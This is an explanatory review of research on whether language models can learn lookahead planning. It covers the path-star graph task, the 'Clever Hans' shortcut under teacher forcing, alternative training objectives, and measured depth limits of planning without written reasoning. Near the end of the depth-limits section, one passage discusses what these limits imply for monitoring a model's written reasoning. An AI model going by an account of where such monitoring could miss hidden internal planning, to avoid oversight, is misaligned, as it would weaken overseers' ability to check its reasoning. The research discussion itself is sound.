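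If the labels range from 0 to 99, guessing every token at random gives a loss of $4 \ln 100 \approx 18.4$. The lookup removes 94% of that without any lookahead. For a graph with $d$ arms, the remaining loss is $\ln d$, all of it on the first node after the start. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) reports that models that fail at the task do spread their probability evenly over the possible first nodes. A model that trains repeatedly on the same graphs can reduce its training loss further by memorising the correct first node for each one, but this doesn't help with new graphs.

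Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. Hans stopped tapping when he noticed involuntary cues from his trainer, and he gave wrong answers when the trainer was absent. The model's cues are the revealed tokens. When it has to write the whole answer itself, it isn't given the 8, so it picks one of the three arms at random and follows that arm correctly. It is as likely to write 4, 9, 1, 3 as 4, 8, 2, 7.

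Many other shortcuts in machine learning rely on patterns that connect the question to the answer. For example, a model might estimate the first digits of a product from the first digits of the numbers it multiplies, and this fails when test problems are longer than the training ones. The Clever Hans cheat instead connects one part of the answer to the next, and it makes the model fail even on new problems of the same kind it trained on. More training data may not help, because the same lookup works on every new training graph.

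### Learning from a single token

Looking up the next node by following the edges is the correct way to finish once a solver has chosen the right arm. But according to Bachmann and Nagarajan, the lookup harms training because it uses up the signal from which the model could have learned to choose the arm.

If the model had to predict the 2 without seeing the 8, it could do so by taking one step back from the goal. After learning that step, it would need only one more to predict the 8. The later tokens could therefore teach the backward search one step at a time. Under teacher forcing, the model instead learns to predict them by lookup, and their loss falls to almost zero. That leaves only the first node to learn the search from, and predicting it requires the whole search at once.

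They then estimate how hard it is to learn the search from that token alone. Let $C$ be a set of simple operations that the network could learn, such as finding a node in the edge list and outputting whatever stands a certain number of places before it. The correct procedure combines $l$ of these operations. If even one is wrong, the search goes off to an arbitrary node and the answer is wrong, so a procedure with one mistake scores no better than one that is entirely wrong. With no partial credit to guide it, the learner has to try combinations until it finds the right one, which takes time on the order of

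$$|C|^{l}$$

With ten candidate operations, the two backward steps in the example allow 100 combinations. An arm of 20 nodes needs 18 backward steps, which allow $10^{18}$ combinations.

The estimate assumes that the model has not learned a similar search from other data, that the arms are not very short, and that there is too little training data for a model to succeed by memorising the possible orders of the edge list. The most questionable assumption is that the learner considers every combination of operations. Path-star uses the same operation at each step, so a learner biased towards repetition would need only about $|C|$ attempts. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge this and suggest that variants of the task with a different operation at each step would remain hard.

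Although they present the estimate as a proposition, they say they have no formal proof of their overall argument. The estimate also doesn't predict where failure should begin, since nobody knows how large $C$ is for a real network. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves a related result for functions that apply $k$ steps in succession to a set of $N$ elements. The result covers learners that rely on approximate averages over their data, a common stand-in for gradient descent. The number of examples or computations these learners need grows exponentially with $k$, even though roughly $Nk$ examples contain enough information to identify the function. Frydenlund's 2025 paper describes the difficulty of learning path-star from the single token as an open question.

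### The experiments

For each shape of graph, Bachmann and Nagarajan generated 200,000 training examples with node labels from 0 to 99, and tested the models on new graphs of the same shape. They trained GPT-Mini, a 12-layer transformer, from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer transformer already trained on ordinary text. They also trained Mamba, a recurrent network. They continued training until the models reproduced the training answers perfectly, where they could. Models that needed less compute made up to 500 passes through the data, in case they began to generalise late.

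All three models did about as well as guessing. On graphs with five arms, where guessing gives 20%, GPT-Mini found the right path 19.1% of the time, GPT-2 Large 19.4% and Mamba 20.2%. With two arms, where guessing gives 50%, all three scored between 48% and 50%. Mamba's failure suggests that the problem is not limited to transformers.

Four further tests looked for the cause. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, in percent:

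| Graph | Standard training | Follows a random first node | Trained on the first node only | Trained without revealed answers | Trained on reversed paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 48.9 | 99.8 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 49.2 | 99.7 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 19.4 | 100 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10.3 | 99.8 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
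| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 3.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

The first row is a problem for the memorisation exception. Two arms of five nodes have eight edges, which can be listed in 40,320 orders, and the 200,000 training examples would have covered nearly all of them. In principle the model could have memorised the answer's position in the list for each order, but its accuracy was still no better than guessing.

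To check for the cheat, the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node, which was usually wrong in graphs with many arms. In the three-arm example, they might have given a model 4 and 9 and checked whether it continued with 1 and 3, even though the goal was 7. On graphs with up to ten arms, all three models continued along the supplied arm at least 95.9% of the time. The 0.0 for 20 arms is hard to reconcile with GPT-2 Large's 3.5% under standard training, because the random node is sometimes correct and the model could evidently complete some correct paths. All the models had trouble fitting the training data for that shape, so the row is less informative than the others.

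In a related test, the researchers gave GPT-Mini the correct first node and had it write the rest. It stayed accurate even on arms of 40 nodes, so the failure comes from choosing the wrong first node rather than from compounding errors.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also argue that no software wrapped around such a model could extract a plan from it. This seems too strong for path-star, which has only a few arms to try. A program that checked the last node and reran the model if that node was wrong would soon reach the right arm. But the program would then be doing the searching, and on a graph with many successive junctions it could take far too long.

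GPT-2 Large still scored at chance when the researchers trained it to predict only the first node. If the cheat had interfered directly with learning that node, removing the later tokens should have helped. The result fits the lost-supervision account, in which learning the lookup has the same effect as deleting the later tokens. Frydenlund found the same thing in a smaller transformer. He calls the cheat a red herring for the remaining question of why a model cannot learn the search when training supplies the goal and the correct first node.

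In teacherless training, a dummy symbol replaces each revealed token. The model has to predict the entire path from the prompt, so it can't look up the 8 when it predicts the 2. The test problems use the same dummy symbols. With this training, GPT-2 Large solved four of the six shapes tested, including one with two arms of ten nodes (98.8%) that is not in the table. GPT-Mini solved only the smallest graph, and Mamba solved none. In most of the failures, the model couldn't even fit the training data, probably because it no longer had an easy rule to start from. Removing the shortcut therefore made the search learnable in some cases but made training harder in general.

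During teacherless training on the graph with five arms, GPT-2 Large learned to predict the later nodes accurately before the earlier ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan had predicted this order. The node just before the goal is the easiest to find from the prompt, and each node then makes the one before it easier to find.

In the last test, the models were trained with ordinary teacher forcing but learned to write the path backwards, as 7, 2, 8, 4. All three models scored at least 96% on every graph shape with up to ten arms, and GPT-2 Large also solved the graphs with 20 arms.

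Other groups have reproduced the basic failure. Frydenlund used two million training graphs and ran the experiment 11 times for each number of arms from two to five. The model learned the reversed task in every run but never learned the forward one. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports that accuracy on new five-arm graphs stayed at chance while the training loss converged.

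In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on graphs with two arms of five nodes. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50% regardless of the amount of data. When the model was also trained to predict the token after next, accuracy reached 100% with 500,000 examples, though the model still wrote one token at a time during the test. The extra prediction also helped on trees that branch at every node, where the lookup shortcut doesn't work, so that shortcut cannot fully explain why next-token training does worse.

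Next-token training sometimes succeeds on path-star. Frydenlund (2025) got it to work by making small changes to the task. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) got it to work by using far more training examples and applying the loss to the graph description as well as the path.

### Why the reversed paths matter

The forward and reversed versions use the same graphs, answer tokens, network, and loss function. Reversing the order of the answer was enough to raise the score from near chance to near 100%. The models can therefore read a shuffled list of edges, 200,000 examples are enough for them to learn to follow the edges, and the networks are large enough for the lookups, so the forward version must fail for some other reason.

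But reversal also reduces how much planning the task requires. After writing 7, the model only has to find the edge that leads into 7, which gives it 2, and then it does the same for 2. Each forward pass does one lookup, and the written path keeps track of the progress. Success on the reversed task therefore doesn't establish that the network could carry out the whole search internally before writing the first node.

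The teacherless results are evidence that GPT-2 Large's 36 layers can hold a solution to the forward task, at least for the smaller graphs. The dummy symbols contain no information about the path, so the model must have found the first node within a single forward pass. Teacher forcing on 200,000 graphs trained the same network but didn't produce a solution. Frydenlund also proves that transformers can solve the task, using RASP, a programming language for describing what a transformer can compute.

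The failure thus depends on the training signal and the data used with it. A network that cannot learn a search from one set of examples might learn it from another, or might already have learned it before the experiment. For the same reason, a commercial chatbot that solves a path-star problem does not refute the argument. In an online FAQ about the paper, Nagarajan explains that the result concerns whether next-token training on many demonstrations would be guaranteed to teach a skill that current models lack. He agrees that chain of thought or reinforcement learning could help, but doubts that they would suit every task.

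### From graphs to stories

Apart from path-star, Bachmann and Nagarajan tested only the addition of three-digit numbers. Writing the sum from left to right takes some lookahead, because the first digit can depend on carries from the later ones. GPT-Mini learned with fewer examples under teacherless training than under standard training, and learned fastest when it wrote the digits in reverse. This is consistent with some kind of cheat, but it is much harder than in path-star to say what the cheat would be, because knowing the first digit of a sum only makes some later digits more likely than others.

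Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same problem affects story writing. In their example, Alex and Bob are fighting an evil king when Bob unexpectedly attacks Alex and loses. Bob then reveals that he is a double agent, who had to attack to keep the king's trust and failed on purpose. The story's author must have decided on this secret before writing the attack. During training, however, a model predicts the explanation from text that already includes the attack and the confession, so simple deduction is enough. The explanation therefore no longer helps the model learn how to set up the attack. The researchers expect such a model to introduce twists at random and force explanations on them afterwards.

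They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text. There is good reason to expect it to be weaker there, because the revealed node in a path-star graph completely determines the next one, whereas a confession leaves many possible next sentences. A model still has to keep track of what each character wants to predict those sentences well. Nagarajan concedes in the *FAQ* that the striking failure requires arms that don't branch, and that language does branch. He also expects a model to solve path-star if its training mixes graphs of different sizes. His remaining claim is that training may still waste data and computing power on the cheat before the model overcomes it.

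In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the revealed "an" rules out "bookkeeper" but leaves thousands of other nouns. Training therefore still rewards the network for connecting financial records with accountants, and the network could use that connection one position earlier to choose "an". In the path-star task, by contrast, once the model has learned to follow edges, training on the later tokens gives it almost no reward for learning anything about the goal.

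*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the story conjecture, using a set of small artificial tasks. The tasks are inspired by riddles such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of the punchline first, because it connects shoes with spies, but it comes last. In the corresponding task, a model learns a network of parents and children, and must write two children followed by the parent they share. Under next-token training, the model can identify the parent as the only node connected to both of the children it has been shown, so it has little reason to choose a parent in advance. It then has to learn pair by pair which children belong together. With $m$ parents who each have $n$ children, that takes on the order of $mn^2$ examples, compared with $mn$ for a model that picks the parent first.

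The researchers measured how often a model's outputs were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. Adding teacherless training to next-token training increased this share nearly fivefold for Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma model on this task and a similar one. Because the next-token models did produce some valid new outputs, the researchers describe the problem as inefficient learning rather than the complete failure seen on path-star. With smaller transformers, the advantage of teacherless training mostly shrank or disappeared. The researchers also tested the method on summarising news articles. At the same level of quality, larger models trained this way wrote slightly more varied summaries on one dataset, but the difference was not always noticeable on the other.

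## How many steps ahead a model can learn to plan without writing them down

Under standard training, Bachmann and Nagarajan's models did no better than chance on path-star graphs. But even the shortest arms in these graphs had five nodes, so a model had to follow three edges back from the goal to find the first node after the start. Later researchers tried shorter arms, different training examples and different objectives. They found that a network can learn to search several steps ahead in a single forward pass, and sometimes many more, depending heavily on its training.

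### Making the path-star task learnable

In 2024, Frydenlund simplified the task until a small autoregressive transformer could learn it. He kept the edges of each arm in order, shuffled only the arms, and put the start and goal before the graph instead of after it. The network then learned the task in all 11 runs for every number of arms from two to five, but it failed in every run when he shuffled all the edges. The success is weak evidence of lookahead because, when the edges are in order, the correct first node is always a fixed distance before the goal in the list, and the network can find it without following edges.

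The task is difficult partly because each position in an autoregressive transformer can only use information from earlier positions. To connect 8→2 with 2→7, the network needs one routine if 8→2 comes first in the list and another if it comes second. Frydenlund also trained a network without this restriction, gave it extra layers, and showed it each training graph with more than one goal. It learned the fully shuffled task in at least 10 of 11 runs for every number of arms, but it is not autoregressive.

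In his 2025 paper, Frydenlund got autoregressive transformers to learn the shuffled task as well. More data was not enough. After 100 million freshly generated graphs, the standard version still failed, even with two arms of five nodes. Each of these changes worked on at least some small graphs:

- hiding some of the revealed answer tokens, or replacing them with random ones
- training the model to rank all the remaining nodes of the path in order, ahead of every other node
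- using a random node on the arm as the goal during training, instead of always the last one
- mixing graphs with arms of different lengths
- training on graphs whose arms have side branches, then testing on ordinary path-star graphs

According to Frydenlund, all of these give the model easier versions of the same search. Take the arm 4→8→2→7. If the goal is 2, the model only has to follow one edge back to reach 8. Once it has learned this, a goal of 7 requires just one more such step. The standard task never includes the one-step version. Mixing arm lengths makes the task learnable even though it doesn't prevent the Clever Hans cheat, so preventing the cheat isn't necessary.

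These successes are fragile. Another group had already tried random goals and concluded they did not help. When Frydenlund repeated the experiment under conditions close to Bachmann and Nagarajan's, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded, so a researcher who ran it once or twice would probably have seen only failures. None of his methods kept working as the graphs gained longer or more arms, and his largest graphs had five arms or 15 nodes per arm.

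Frydenlund also tested whether choosing an arm was the hard part. Before giving the answer, the model had to list the first and last node of every arm, in sorted order. This requires matching the two ends of each arm but not choosing between arms, yet only 4 of 80 runs succeeded. The models identified the first nodes and the last nodes but could not match them. He concludes that the task is hard because the model must reconstruct the arms, and he questions whether it is a planning problem. Tracing an arm back from the goal still counts as lookahead, but the task is a poor test of whether a model can compare alternatives.

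### Learning from easy and hard searches together

The best results come from training on many depths at once. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) gave models graphs with one-way edges and no loops, and asked for the next node on a path from the start to the goal. They measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly how many steps a solver must search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

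In randomly generated graphs, most problems need a lookahead of only one or two steps. A model trained on them did badly on problems that needed more, even at lookaheads that occurred occasionally in its training data. The researchers therefore built a balanced training set in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common and simple cues did not reveal the answer. After training on 883 million of these examples, a six-layer transformer solved new problems almost perfectly at every lookahead in that range. A model trained on lookaheads up to 12 also managed 13 and 14, but nothing higher.

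Six layers can cover 20 steps because each layer can join paths found by earlier layers, rather than extending a path by one edge. Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights and inputs to find out which ones affected the answer, and reconstructed a procedure that they call path merging. For each node, the network stores a set of nodes that can be reached from it. If the set for 8 contains 2 and the set for 2 contains 7, the next layer can add 7 to the set for 8. The network does this for all nodes at once, and the distance covered can double with every layer, so six layers could in principle reach $2^6 = 64$ steps.

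Theoretical work supports this exponential growth. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) uses the same kind of doubling in a proof that splits a path of up to $2r$ edges into two pieces of at most $r$ edges each. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can work out which nodes are connected in graphs with a diameter of up to $3^L$. The number of layers therefore doesn't explain why a 12-layer or 36-layer model fails to look three edges ahead.

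The main models in the study by Saparov and colleagues were not autoregressive, since every position could use information from every other. The researchers also trained autoregressive versions, which had the same trouble with scale. As the graphs grew, fewer training runs succeeded, and making the models larger did not help. A network may therefore be able to represent a 20-step search but be unlikely to learn it, even from hundreds of millions of well-chosen examples.

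Training on examples that are too hard can also teach a model the wrong method. Ye and colleagues prove that, in their setting, graphs within the $3^L$ limit push the network towards the correct algorithm, while larger graphs push it towards a heuristic based on how many edges each node has. Ordinary transformers also learned the algorithm when their training data was restricted to graphs within the limit. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) reports a similar shortcut in models trained to answer graph questions immediately, whose accuracy depended strongly on how many edges led into each candidate answer. Path-star graphs rule out this kind of shortcut because all the arms look alike.

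### Training at a single depth

Xu and colleagues asked whether a model can learn the search without easier examples to build on. They used star graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 arms and trained each model on one shape at a time. The model had to output only the first node of the correct arm, so there were no later answer tokens to exploit. Training rewarded only the right final answer and gave no credit for an almost correct search.

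Xu and colleagues measure depth as the number of edges from the centre to the goal. The arm 4→8→2→7 has a depth of three, although a solver working backwards from the goal reaches the answer, 8, after two edges. They leave out depth two, where the answer is the node next to the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan's arms of five nodes have a depth of four by this measure.

Guessing is right half the time with two arms but only a tenth of the time with ten, so the researchers converted accuracy into a skill score. For a graph with $k$ arms,

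$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Skill is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance. They credited a model with a depth if, for at least one of the five numbers of arms, the probability of matching its skill by guessing was at most $10^{-5}$. They then increased the depth by one and trained the original model again, repeating this until it failed.

The table gives the number of arm settings, out of five, in which each model beat chance after training:

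| Model | Training graphs per setting | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, trained from scratch | 100,000 | 4 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 5 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 5 | 4 | 0 | not tested |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 0 | not tested |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

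Alibaba's Qwen models are open models, and the numbers in their names give their size in billions of parameters. The small transformer has 1.6 million parameters, and GPT-4o learned to plan only two steps further ahead than it did. Size helped more with the number of arms. The small transformer could not handle ten arms at depth three, but every larger model could.

Whenever a model beat chance, its skill was at least 0.96, so almost no results fell between success and failure. During training, the small transformer first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which gives chance accuracy. It then either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or began memorising the training graphs. The larger models went through the same two stages. This pattern fits Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument that a search with one wrong step does no better than a guess.

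The small transformer's success at depth three means the claim of complete failure needs revising, but it does not contradict the original experiments, which began at depth four. Xu and colleagues also failed to teach the transformer depth four when they increased its layers from eight to 16 or 32. The smallest of Frydenlund's 100 million graphs also had depth four, so a shortage of data is probably not the only reason for the failure.

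The limits for larger models are less certain. GPT-4o was trained on only 100 graphs per setting because of the cost, and it might have learned to plan past depth five with more. Qwen 3-32B learned depth five on graphs with four and five arms but not on those with two, three or ten. Neither the number of arms nor the size of the graph explains this pattern, so it may be partly due to chance in training.

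### How good "better than chance" is

OpenAI does not let outsiders fine-tune GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues tested it by prompting, with its hidden reasoning turned off. It reached depth five without examples and depth seven with three solved examples in the prompt. With examples, its average skill was 0.82 at depth five and 0.63 at depth six, so reaching a depth does not mean solving problems reliably at that depth. At depth eight, it was no longer detectably better than guessing.

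The threshold also depends on the number of test problems. GPT-5.4 was tested on only 100 per setting, compared with 2,048 for the Qwen models. On graphs with ten arms, it needed 26 correct answers to count as better than chance. Its skill of 0.17 at depth six without examples corresponds to 25 correct answers, one too few. With 2,048 problems, a skill of about 0.03 would have been enough. Its skill at depth six was positive for all five arm counts, so it probably had some ability there, which would make its official limit of five too low.

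The result for GPT-5.4 also doesn't show what the model learned from final answers alone, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which similar problems were in its training data. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, is the newest model in the study. Seven steps is therefore a rough measurement of one model, and stronger models have come out since.

### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

Xu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models could solve deeper problems than those they had trained on. Qwen 3-32B, trained only at depth five, still did better than chance at depth eight. Models trained directly on depths six, seven or eight did no better than chance. A model can therefore carry out at least part of a search at a depth it cannot learn from directly. The paper gives eight as the overall depth limit, although one passage implies nine for GPT-4o.

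The mistakes on deeper problems also suggest that the models had learned a real search. In 95% of its errors, Qwen 2.5-7B named a node on the correct arm that was too far from the centre. In the small example, this would mean answering 2 instead of 8. A model guessing among the centre's neighbours would not make this mistake. The model seems to have traced the arm back from the goal and stopped too early. The skill score counts such an answer as wrong, so a model that always finds the right arm can score below zero.

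In the small transformer, Xu and colleagues looked for the same backward search in the attention from the last position, where the network produces its answer. They measured the share of attention to the edge list that fell on the correct arm's edges. If attention were spread evenly over a graph with $k$ arms, this share would be $1/k$. In the networks that had failed at depth four, the share was almost exactly $1/k$, at 0.34 with three arms, 0.25 with four and 0.20 with five. It was clearly higher in the networks that had succeeded at depth three with three or more arms. Of these, the networks with four and five arms attended to the goal in early layers and to edges progressively closer to the centre in later layers.

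With two arms, the share stayed near one half even when the network succeeded. The network may have followed one arm and picked the other if the first did not end at the goal. The researchers did not change the attention to see whether the answers changed, so their evidence for a mechanism is weaker than that from the interventions by Saparov and colleagues.

Another experiment more directly separated discovering the strategy from executing it. The researchers taught the small transformer to write the path backwards from the goal, then removed the written steps one at a time during training until only the answer was left. On graphs with two arms, it learned to search internally up to depth six, compared with three when it had to find the strategy by itself. On graphs with three or more arms, it still failed from depth four onwards, so it also had trouble executing the strategy once taught.

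Xu and colleagues see these limits as encouraging for monitoring written reasoning, because a model that cannot plan far ahead internally has to write its plan down. This argument holds only if training offers no easier way to learn internal planning. The limits apply to models that learn from problems of one depth at a time, whereas a six-layer network trained on mixed depths learned to plan 20 steps ahead. Ordinary training data contains problems of many depths, and it is unclear how often the limits apply to commercial models.

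### When the graph is in the weights

When a prompt contains a new graph, the model has to connect the edges on the spot. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) instead used a single very large, fixed path-star graph. Some training examples gave a node and asked for a neighbour, so that the model memorised every edge in both directions. Others gave the end of an arm and asked for the path from the centre. The path examples left out about a quarter of the arms, so the model had seen the edges of those arms separately but never the whole path.

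A transformer trained with ordinary next-token prediction could find the 6- to 10-step paths on these unseen arms, even when the researchers trained it only on the first node of each path, so that it got no help from the later nodes. The graphs had up to 50,000 nodes, and on some of them the transformer was right 100% of the time. Mamba, the recurrent network that had failed when the graph was in the prompt, succeeded here too.

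This is hard to explain if the model stores each edge as an entry in a lookup table. Let $\Phi(u)$ be the list of numbers that represents node $u$ in the network. In a lookup table, the score for $v$ as a neighbour of $u$ would be

$$\Phi(u)^{\top} W \, \Phi(v)$$

where the matrix $W$ records which nodes share an edge and the vectors $\Phi$ are arbitrary labels. Finding the first node from the end of an arm would take one lookup per step, and learning to chain them together should be as hard as before. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the vectors were not arbitrary. The end of an arm and its first node had more similar vectors than nodes on different arms, even though the two had never appeared together in training. The score then looks more like

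$$\Phi(u) \cdot \Phi(v)$$

which is high for nodes that lie close together in the graph. The researchers call this geometric memory. To choose the right arm, the model only has to find the neighbour of the centre whose vector best matches the goal's, which is one comparison however long the arm is. When the researchers froze the vectors at arbitrary values, the model failed at path-finding, as the lookup account would predict.

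It is unclear why training produces this arrangement. It appeared even when the model trained only on single edges, so the need to find paths did not create it. Limited capacity does not explain it either, because the networks were large enough for a lookup table. On small graphs they formed one within two training steps, while the arrangement took about 100. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that it arises because gradient descent tends to emphasise the broad structure of a graph, but they show this only for a much simpler network.

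Geometric memory is an exception to the argument about exponentially many combinations, because the model never has to learn the chain of lookups. Training has already placed related nodes close together, so the model can answer without searching, much as someone who knows a city can set off in the right direction without tracing a route. This works only if the graph stays the same.

Factual questions are a less clean test of the same ability. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models on made-up facts and found that they could combine two facts without written reasoning if the facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt, but otherwise failed. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports some progress with facts that models already know. One of its questions asks which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age when he died. Google's Gemini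 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of questions that combined two facts and 34% of those that combined three, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. These questions measure multi-step recall rather than planning, because they don't involve choosing between paths.

### Training objectives that reward looking ahead

If next-token training wastes the signal from later tokens, another solution is to change what the model has to predict. In multi-token prediction, the network has several outputs at each position, and each one predicts a token further ahead. For $k$ outputs and a text of $T$ tokens, the loss is

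$$L = -\frac{1}{kT}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P_j(r_{t+j} \mid r_1,\dots,r_t)$$

where $P_j$ is the probability that output $j$ gives to the token $j$ places ahead. With $k = 1$ this is ordinary next-token prediction. With $k = 2$, the network in the example has to predict the 2 before it has seen the 8, so the Clever Hans cheat doesn't help, and the network gets the easier subproblem that the standard task lacks.

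Huang and colleagues show how multi-token prediction works in a two-layer network. They prove that the extra output gives the first layer its own training signal, which teaches it to attend to the goal. The second layer then learns to find the edge that leads to the goal. The proof covers only arms of three nodes, where the answer is right next to the goal, but they saw similar attention patterns in an eight-layer network on graphs with five arms of five nodes each.

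The gains on other problems vary widely. On 3-SAT, where the task is to find true or false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% with seven-token prediction. On Countdown, where the task is to combine given numbers into a target number, it rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) tested a version of Blocksworld in which the model learns paths through a fixed graph of states. With the largest training set, two-token prediction raised accuracy from 77.9% to 79.3%, and a more elaborate version with extra layers reached 85.7%.

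Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that training a model to predict several future tokens made its ordinary next-token predictions considerably worse. Their own method, which trains the network to predict its next internal state as well as the next token, solved close to 100% of path-star problems on every shape of graph they tried.

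These methods change only the training. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, also give the model more computation when it answers. In their method, latent lookahead, the model feeds its final-layer activity back into the network several times before writing a token, each time as if it were the next token. Training pushes each of these internal states to predict one of the coming tokens, and the later states can revise the earlier ones. The model then writes only the next token.

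The researchers trained two-layer transformers on four kinds of puzzle. ProsQA gives a graph and asks which of two nodes can be reached from the start. For comparison, they also trained a model with pause tokens, dummy symbols that give the network the same number of extra positions but no training signal about the future. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Next-token training | With pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
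|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| ProsQA | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| Mazes | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

The maze gain is six mazes out of 200, which could easily be chance. The Sudoku gains are larger, and adding layers to an ordinary transformer did not match them. With 32 layers, it solved only 80% of the 4×4 puzzles. But latent lookahead runs the network many times before it writes anything, so these results do not show that a model can plan further in one forward pass.

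Noci and colleagues also tried adding latent lookahead to two small pretrained language models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Results on mathematics and logic problems were mixed, and about the same overall as with ordinary fine-tuning. The models seemed to have trouble learning to look ahead this way after pretraining, and the researchers suggest building it into pretraining instead.

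## What changes when the model writes out its reasoning

The depth limits that Xu and colleagues measured apply to models that must answer immediately. A model that can write out its reasoning before answering may avoid them. On a path-star graph, for example, it can write the path in reverse, which even small models learn easily, and then copy the correct first node from its own text.

### Serial computation through tokens

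In a network with $L$ layers, information passes through at most $L$ layers on its way from the prompt to the next token. Later positions can read the activity of earlier ones, but each layer only reads what lower layers have computed. A result from the top layer can therefore get back to the bottom only as a written token. After $T$ tokens of reasoning, the longest possible chain of dependent steps is

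$$L(T+1)$$

layers. With 36 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is about 36,000. But the channel is narrow. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, so a model needs many tokens to record something like the position of every block.

The theoretical gain depends on how much the model may write. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that transformers with a slightly generalised architecture can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, if they may write a polynomial number of tokens. A logarithmic number of tokens adds very little. These results describe what some transformer could do, but training may not find that transformer.

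Extra tokens can also help when they contain nothing useful. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when the prompt included filler such as a string of numbers. Because the filler is fixed in advance, it cannot carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom, and only gives the network more positions to compute in. An improvement from written reasoning therefore doesn't prove that the model used what it wrote.

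### The constant-time argument

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati and colleagues illustrate their argument with the yes-or-no question of whether a theorem follows from a set of facts in first-order logic. A program that searches for a proof will eventually find one if it exists, but may run forever if there is none, so no time limit is long enough for every case. A language model takes no longer to produce its next token when the question is hard, so it must get some of these questions wrong. When it answers correctly, the answer may come from memory or pattern finding, which *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* distinguishes from principled reasoning.

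This argument is sound for single tokens, but it proves less about planning than it seems to. A symbolic planner with a 30-minute limit can't settle every logical question either, and some planning problems don't require search. In Blocksworld, for example, a solver can always put every block on the table and rebuild from there.

The argument also doesn't cover a model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers, because the model's total computing time varies. Kambhampati and colleagues respond in a footnote that chain of thought changes the nature of the original prompt or training. It does, but the same network still writes every token, so their response only narrows the argument to models that answer immediately.

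What remains is an empirical question about whether models spend more tokens on problems that need more work. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers with half a billion parameters to find shortest paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example included a written record of A*, a search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell $n$ with the lowest value of

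$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g$ is the number of steps from the start and $h$ is an estimate of the number left. The trained models wrote similar records before answering, but the length of these records was largely unrelated to how much computation the maze required. In a Blocksworld study from Google DeepMind, by contrast, the amount of reasoning rose steadily with the length of the plan.

### Blocksworld as a path-star problem

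In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) treat Blocksworld as a generalised path-star task, with the table as the centre and each tower as an arm. The prompt lists facts such as `on(b34, b3)` in shuffled order, so the solver has to reconstruct the towers, much as it has to reconstruct the arms from shuffled edges in the path-star task.

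One of their easier problems has 50 blocks in six towers, and the goal is to put b3 on b16. Seven blocks cover b3, and the first step in clearing it is to unstack b37 from b14. To find that b37 is on top, the solver has to start at b3 and follow seven facts up the tower: b34, b26, b50, b46, b15, b14, b37. The later steps are much easier, because "unstack b37 from b14" already includes the next block to move, b14. As in path-star, most of the lookahead is needed for the first choice.

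The shortest plan has a simple formula. For a set $\mathcal{T}$ of target blocks that must form a new tower, with $\mathrm{depth}(b)$ blocks on top of target $b$,

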